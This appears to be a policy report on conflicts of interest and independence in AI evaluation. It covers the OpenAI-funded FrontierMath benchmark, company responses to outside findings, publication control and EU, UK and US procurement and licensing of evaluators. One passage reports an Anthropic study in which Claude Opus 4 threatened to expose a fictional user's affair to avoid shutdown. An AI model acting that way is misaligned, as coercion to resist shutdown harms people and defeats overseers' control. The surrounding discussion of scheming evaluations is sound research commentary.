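### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

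FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-documented case of a test with ties to an AI company. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems. When Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems. Epoch AI didn't mention in the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of over 25%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

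In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the o3 launch. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had not said which one. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

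Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problem statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems.

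OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material. Several people who commented on the post thought this missed the main problem. OpenAI could run the test on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raised the score, without training on the questions. Its models would then really be better at mathematics, so the score wouldn't be false. But OpenAI would have a development tool that its rivals lacked, and some contributors had thought they were helping to warn of dangerous progress.

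The holdout set was also weaker than it first sounded. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said in January that the team was still developing it. He believed OpenAI's score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI ran its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would see even the holdout questions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to answer them.

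In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and it scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the 25% OpenAI reported the previous December was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing power, and that the December results also included a lower figure. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much elicitation matters than of cheating.

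Epoch AI has since published exactly what OpenAI holds, which lets readers compare the two groups of problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Part of the test | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

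If the model had memorised answers, it should have done better in the first column on both rows. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the test for cheating is fairly weak. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/237 + 0.42 × 0.58/53) ≈ 15 percentage points

so the true advantage on the problems OpenAI holds could be as large as 25 points, or there could be none. The comparison also can't detect the subtler benefit of using the test to guide development, since that would raise both columns.

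OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4, the hardest part of the test. Epoch AI holds back 20 of the Tier 4 questions as well as their solutions, which answers Romer's objection for that tier. Epoch AI's website now carries a permanent notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access.

OpenAI's access also helped get the benchmark's errors corrected. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that OpenAI noticed more errors in the problems than expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for errors, because its models lose marks for correct answers when the answer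 key is wrong, but the corrections helped every company's models.

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier, scoring 97.6% (40 of the 41 private problems) and solving the last problem that no earlier model had solved. The best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 90.2% without any access to the problems, so OpenAI's access can't explain most of the rise. The affair did its lasting damage to the contributors, who had agreed to the work without knowing whom it was for.

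### Do companies act on outside findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, studied how companies respond when outsiders find a problem. The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. Using the AI companies' own safety frameworks, the team classed 211 findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard, and 179 of those met the team's criteria for significant risk.

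The researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86.0%). They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, which may be sensible for some hacking flaws, would count as not having responded. So 86% is closer to an upper limit on how often companies did nothing.

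Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but had taken binding action in only one case. An evaluator that wants a problem fixed must therefore usually persuade the company, which is another reason to stay on good terms with it. The Belfer study can't show whether evaluators hold back for that reason, because it could count only what they published.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to manage these pressures with rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote a standard called AEF-1. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators' proposed minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, among other subjects. Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of the work. Kalkar and colleagues support a strict recusal rule that covers anyone who owns shares in the company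 under test or has a close relative who does.

SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets each condition:

| AEF-1 condition | What SecureBio says it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Requests versions close to the one going on sale, and versions without safety filters or safety training. Says in its report if the access was too limited. |
| Few conflicts of interest | Sometimes asks a company to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Discloses its funding and other conflicts. |
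| Control of the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public reports. Lets the developer point out confidential business information first. |
| Open methods and results | Reports which tests it ran, the model's settings, the length of access and the scores. |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and says whether this affects its conclusions. Developers can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. |

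SecureBio adds some protections for the tests themselves. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest. It gives companies only summary statistics, so they can't work on individual questions, and it forbids them from training on any of its material.

These rules are sensible, but the description of them comes from SecureBio itself. Even with a ban on pay that depends on results, SecureBio could still hope for another contract, and it also licenses tests to several AI companies. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, which fits badly with controlling its own reports unless Anthropic uses the approval only to protect confidential or dangerous details.

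### Who controls publication?

AI companies promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside them, and the main dispute since then has been over what those evaluators may publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would control their own methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

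AI companies reasonably fear leaks, since an evaluator may later work for a rival. But a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk. For example, the way a company trained a model may explain why it misbehaves. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a term gives the company a lot of power if it also decides what counts as confidential.

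OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research deals with part of this problem. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, so readers can at least tell that something is missing.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that sets out evaluators' minimum conditions, which are independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

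The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, doesn't meet that last condition. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

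Like Arthur Andersen with Enron, Faculty checks a client with which it has other business. After Enron collapsed, the US passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. This doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient, but if it publishes a mild report, readers won't be able to tell whether the model was safe or Faculty was protecting its other business with the client. Anthropic has been discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid this particular problem.

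### Governments, foundations and effective altruism

Builders without commercial ties have interests too. A government may want to attract AI investment or help its own companies beat foreign ones, and it may reward or punish a company for political reasons. The US administration has stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments and told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Government institutes also rely on AI companies for early access, much as METR does, so they can face pressure from those companies as well as from their ministers.

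*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public evaluation institutes with independent governance, open methods and regular public reports, protected by law from the companies they test. That protection would help the institutes resist pressure from companies, but not necessarily from the government. A legal duty to publish would probably help more against government pressure, because ministers would find it harder to suppress awkward results.

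Foundations mostly influence which tests exist. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that the money for outside evaluation comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. A foundation worried about pandemics will pay for virology tests. Those tests can still be accurate, but nobody may pay for tests of unfair hiring software.

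Curi reports that critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into preventing AI catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in this argument, since they all belong to a foundation for independent evaluation and want more attention to everyday harms.

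The two halves of the complaint imply opposite errors, since someone close to an AI company might play down a danger, while someone who expects a catastrophe might exaggerate it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute said that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and often led to exaggerated interpretations. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the report showed a method "effectively designed to grab headlines".

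His example was a study in which Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the user's affair if he shut it down. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, said the team had deliberately made the demonstration as shocking as possible and closed off the model's other options one by one. Lynch and other researchers reply that such tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances, which helps identify real dangers. That is a fair defence of the test, but not of headlines that omitted the circumstances. The study is also evidence against a simple theory of commercial bias, since Anthropic's researchers produced an alarming result about their own company's product.

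METR's main reply to its critics is that AI companies don't fund it. This addresses the criticism about money but not the one about shared beliefs, which are much harder to disclose or measure than funding. Hiring people who disagree about the risks would help more than asking everyone to have no opinion.

### Can checkable tests make motives matter less?

Who built a test matters less if anyone can repeat it and verify the answers. Epoch AI's newest mathematics test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), comes close to this. It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all unsolved in August 2026, so no funder could have had the answers in advance. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody can mark a wrong proof generously. Epoch AI has also published all the code. GPT-6 Astra solved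 two problems and the other four models solved none.

The builder still made choices that affect the score. One mathematician, Thomas Bloom, picked the problems, and Epoch AI limited each attempt to $300 of computing. In extra attempts with larger budgets and different software, Astra solved five problems in total, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. A company could truthfully advertise either 3% or 7%. But readers can judge these choices because they can see the budget and the problems.

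Most tests can't be this open, but keeping questions private hides mistakes. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems for over a year, and the company with access to the problems noticed the errors. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says that evaluators should be explicit about what a test is for. The AI Security Institute's summary of the piece adds that they should state their methods but hold back sensitive details, such as data on weapons and hacking. A second evaluator with permission to see everything would have to check tests in those subjects.

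Repeating a test also can't reveal that the first tester made a weak effort at elicitation unless the second tester tries harder, which takes access, time and money. It can't show which tests are missing, either. A company could publish ten honest, repeatable results on mathematics and never test whether its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it.

A builder's motives matter least for a puzzle that a computer can mark, and most for a secret test about weapons, a hand-tuned attack, or a judgement about whether a model's strange behaviour is dangerous. For the last three, a second builder with different funders and expectations is a better safeguard than a declaration of independence by the first.

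## How can governments get evaluations they cannot build themselves?

A government that can't build a test can buy one, use a free one, pay a university to develop the method, or push AI companies to hire outside evaluators. The European Union's AI Office has mostly chosen to buy. The office has to enforce the AI Act against companies that are mainly American, and its safety unit has just over 40 people.

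### The EU's six contracts

In 2025 the Office invited bids for technical help worth €9.08 million (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists six separate contracts, called lots. Five cover particular risks and the sixth covers software for testing agents.

The contractor for each risk holds workshops with the Office to work out how harm could happen and which results should count as worrying. It then builds new tests, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure for using them. The Office can also order red-teaming or uplift studies. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives the budget for each lot.

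| Lot | Budget | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI leads, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| Hacking | €2 million | Capgemini leads, with Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR works on this risk for the Office; lead unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI does red-teaming as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
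| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group leads, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The hacking entry is partly inferred. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* doesn't identify the tender, but the tasks it describes match that lot.

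The contracts went to two consultancies, Capgemini and Technopolis, and to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. SamuelK, who advises organisations on EU procurement, was therefore partly right in his earlier complaint that AI tenders usually go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork better than the subject. The split fits the supply of experts, since many more firms can test AI models for hacking ability than for knowledge of virology.

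All three known leads also needed partners. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI contributes red-teaming, SecureBio contributes biology, and SaferAI contributes risk modelling. The bidding rules may explain some of this, since SamuelK advised any organisation with fewer than 15 people to find a partner. But it would be hard to name one European organisation with all three skills. FAR.AI, SecureBio and METR are all American, so the EU now depends less on AI companies' own tests but no less on American expertise.

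The budgets are small for the work described. FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, so six organisations share about €600,000 a year, roughly what IFP allows for two technical employees. Paying volunteers in a laboratory trial like Active Site's would use about two-thirds of that annual sum. The Office would need extra money for any large uplift study.

A government could instead get more out of other people's trials. Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, describes a proposal by Jasper Götting of SecureBio for "correlates of uplift". Researchers running a trial would record where volunteers got stuck and where the model helped them, then find or write benchmark questions about the same difficulties. If scores on those questions matched the laboratory results, a regulator could test each new model on the questions without repeating the trial. The match might not hold for much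 more capable models, so somebody would still need to run a new trial occasionally.

The Commission will keep the new tests private so that AI companies can't train on them, and it will still have them after a contractor leaves. Privacy matters in biology because SecureBio (2026) will also supply ready-made tests that AI companies already know, such as its Virology Capabilities Test. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. SecureBio's contract includes quality checks and human baselines, though an evaluator outside the consortium would be a better judge of its work. SecureBio also licenses tests to the companies the Commission regulates, so the Commission should ask how SecureBio keeps that work separate from the contract.

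Contracts can also be slow to arrange. FAR.AI announced its lot in February 2026, but news of the hacking consortium came only in November, three months after the Commission began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models. By then the EU had more permanent plans. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission will pay for a separate European capacity to evaluate models' hacking abilities, which should be working in 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre will also create a secure platform where organisations can test AI in simulated environments.

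### British and American contracts

The UK's AI Security Institute has far more builders than the EU's AI Office, but it buys tests too. Its parent department at the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the contracts:

- In September 2024 Pattern Labs, an American firm that later renamed itself Irregular, won £459,000 to plan a set of hacking tests and write questions for them. The notice from DSIT (2024) also asks the firm to justify why the set is comprehensive.
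- In October 2024 Smarter Society won £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) explains that the institute wanted to "massively increase" the number it had.
- In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK won £5 million for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations.
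- In October 2025 SaferAI won about £63,500 to review the institute's methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records one bid and cites a lack of competition "for technical reasons".

The Rethink Priorities contract is worth more than half of the EU's whole tender. With 18 bidders, the British institute could be selective, and it gave quality 70% of the marks and price only 20%. The SaferAI contract is much smaller, but paying someone to look for faults in your methods is probably good value. SaferAI now works for both the institute and the EU, which is another sign of how few specialists there are.

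SecureBio describes the EU contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. If the two governments use similar tests, they may find it easier to compare results, but they could also share blind spots.

CAISI has also let a company test models on its behalf. In February 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it authorised Scale AI as its first outside evaluator, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two were to develop the criteria together, for subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have its model tested once and then share the results with institutes around the world.

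That arrangement could save a small institute a lot of work, and it opened testing to developers too small to get CAISI's attention. But developers choose whether to share their results, so the government may never see the bad ones. Scale AI also earns most of its money by supplying training data to AI developers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it, which gives it a conflict of interest when it evaluates models from Meta or Meta's rivals.

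Neither arrangement would suit a test built on state secrets. For such a test, the US could use its federally funded research and development centres, which universities and nonprofits run for government sponsors. The executive order of June 2026 set up a secret process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors.

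These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Department of Defense for money rather than on AI companies. They could catch technical errors in a secret test but might be reluctant to tell the department that the whole approach was wrong.

### University grants and free tools

Grants are better for developing new methods than for getting a finished test by a deadline. In June 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, working with CAISI, announced AI Forge. Turner's newsletter describes it as a programme of one-year university projects, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, on understanding how models work inside, keeping control of them, and making them resistant to attacks. At that stage the agencies were still asking universities what they could do.

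The largest AI Forge projects would cost more than the EU's three-year CBRN contract, so the funding could remove the computing shortage that holds academics back. AI Forge does less to maintain tests, because a one-year project ends before anyone knows how long its test will stay useful. Lead researchers will probably have to be US citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many people who work in American AI laboratories.

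Universities must also share what they produce with the other participants, including AI companies, preferably under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. This rule is good for software and methods but would be bad for test questions that a regulator hopes to keep secret.

A government with almost no budget can start with Inspect, the UK institute's free toolkit. Each Inspect test has a set of tasks, a method for having the model attempt them, and a scoring method. Builders can change each part separately, so an institute in another country could use its own tasks and keep the rest. The contractor for the EU's agent software could presumably build on Inspect too.

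Inspect may be all the software a small country needs for tests of ordinary behaviour or local languages. But it doesn't provide experts, computing or access to unreleased models, and anyone can read the ready-made tests in Inspect Evals.

### Helping a market to grow

Governments can also help evaluators find work and do it well. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies accredit evaluators, take on some of their legal liability, arrange their access to models, and require reports. Parts of this proposal are now in place.

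| Measure | What exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | California and Connecticut have created schemes for approving evaluators; the EU is discussing requirements | Agreed standards and bodies that can certify evaluators |
| Access | EU rules on how companies must open their models to evaluation; CAISI's voluntary agreements | A route for evaluators whom no government has appointed |
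| Liability | A US draft bill would protect licensed evaluators from most lawsuits | No such protection in the state laws described below |
| Required reports | Illinois will require yearly outside audits | The audits start only in 2028 |

The EU has made the most progress on access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on the technical means companies must use to give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it protects confidential information. An American nonprofit working for the Commission could therefore gain legal access to a model whose developer would rather not share it.

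It is harder for the Commission to arrange access for other European organisations. Euronews (2026) reports that the process for choosing who gets early access to models with advanced hacking abilities often lacks transparency, and that Brussels has to negotiate with the US. The Commission is preparing a "blueprint" to clarify how European organisations can get access.

On accreditation, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on how independent and well qualified outside evaluators should be. The Office has since presented a report on the workshop. This is a sensible start, but the EU began enforcing its rules before it had settled who was fit to do the outside evaluations those rules rely on.

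Liability has received the least attention. An evaluator could be sued if it approves a model that later causes harm, and a small nonprofit might not survive a lawsuit even if it won. The draft Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would help new evaluators enter the market, but it would also protect careless ones. A government could instead cover only losses above a fixed amount, giving evaluators some reason to be careful.

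### Laws and pledges that create demand

Evaluators also need customers. Kalkar and colleagues list the US laws and proposals on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs, but AI companies don't have to use them |
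| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A state commission studies whether IVOs would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence for IVOs |
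| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits every six months by IVOs that CAISI licenses |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers every six months |

Of the enacted laws, only the one in Illinois requires AI companies to hire an outside assessor. Connecticut's law lets a company that passes an IVO's assessment use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That incentive could attract customers to the IVOs, but it also gives companies a reason to look for the most lenient of the five.

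The federal proposals have changed since the summer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December 2026 that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but neither proposal is law.

The most immediate demand comes from the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

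None of this guarantees new tests. An auditor can read a company's risk report, check its records and rerun its tests without building anything. The six companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, so they will almost certainly hire people who use existing methods. Governments that want better tests will have to ask for them specifically, as the EU did.

### Is licensing running ahead of the evaluators?

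Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers are licensing IVOs before anyone has agreed how to judge them. There are no established criteria for certifying an AI evaluator and no institution to do it. Few evaluation methods have gone through the kind of validation that drug regulators expect of a laboratory test. The Illinois law, for example, requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies they audit, but it doesn't specify an authority to designate them.

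One proposal is to borrow from forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests. An AI evaluator could receive some test cases disguised as ordinary work, so that it couldn't make a special effort on them. Its licence would cover only the subjects in which it had shown skill, so a firm that was good at evaluating AI tutors for schools would need a separate licence to evaluate AI hacking abilities.

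Standards are indeed missing, but that isn't a good reason to delay the laws. Few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire one, and Illinois has left more than a year to prepare. Kalkar and colleagues themselves recommend starting with what a regulator can check now, such as expertise and quality procedures, and adding stricter requirements as methods improve. The White House deadline is harder to defend because it leaves almost no time for that.

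A regulator would need a quick set of tests for each new model as well as a yearly audit. Kalkar and colleagues note that the leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a company would release about six models between yearly audits. They also want each finding to apply only to the version tested, which means an audit's findings would not cover those later models.

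Their second objection is that the plans concentrate on catastrophes at a few large AI companies and neglect the hospitals, schools and employers that use AI. Their list partly supports this. The three measures that provide for regular audits, one in Illinois and the two federal proposals, all focus on catastrophic risk, but the other five don't. Connecticut's, for example, lets the state set the standards for risk and harm.

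Kalkar and colleagues also cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. It would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. A hiring program that unfairly rejected thousands of people would not meet those criteria.

There is still a good case for putting catastrophic risks first in compulsory audits of AI developers. Outsiders can already test for many everyday harms with an ordinary account, but testing for weapons knowledge usually requires more access. Existing regulators also cover some everyday uses, such as medical devices. However, these reasons don't justify governments paying only for tests of catastrophic risks. The EU's tender allocates only €1.2 million, or 13% of its total, to sociotechnical risks, but that is enough to start building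 tests that few companies would pay for.

Governments also buy AI, and they can use their position as buyers to get information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer to handle requests for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely figures, which hampered later audits. A public body could avoid this by requiring auditor access in the purchase contract.

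Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. American drug companies have similarly paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. The fund would let a government with a small budget get many more evaluations without letting companies choose their own evaluators. A country with no large AI companies would find it harder to collect the money, though it could charge companies that sell AI there.

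Most of the fund would pay evaluators for particular assessments, but part of it would provide grants for reusable methods, training and new organisations. These grants matter most for building tests, because an evaluator paid for a single assessment has little reason to make something its competitors can use.
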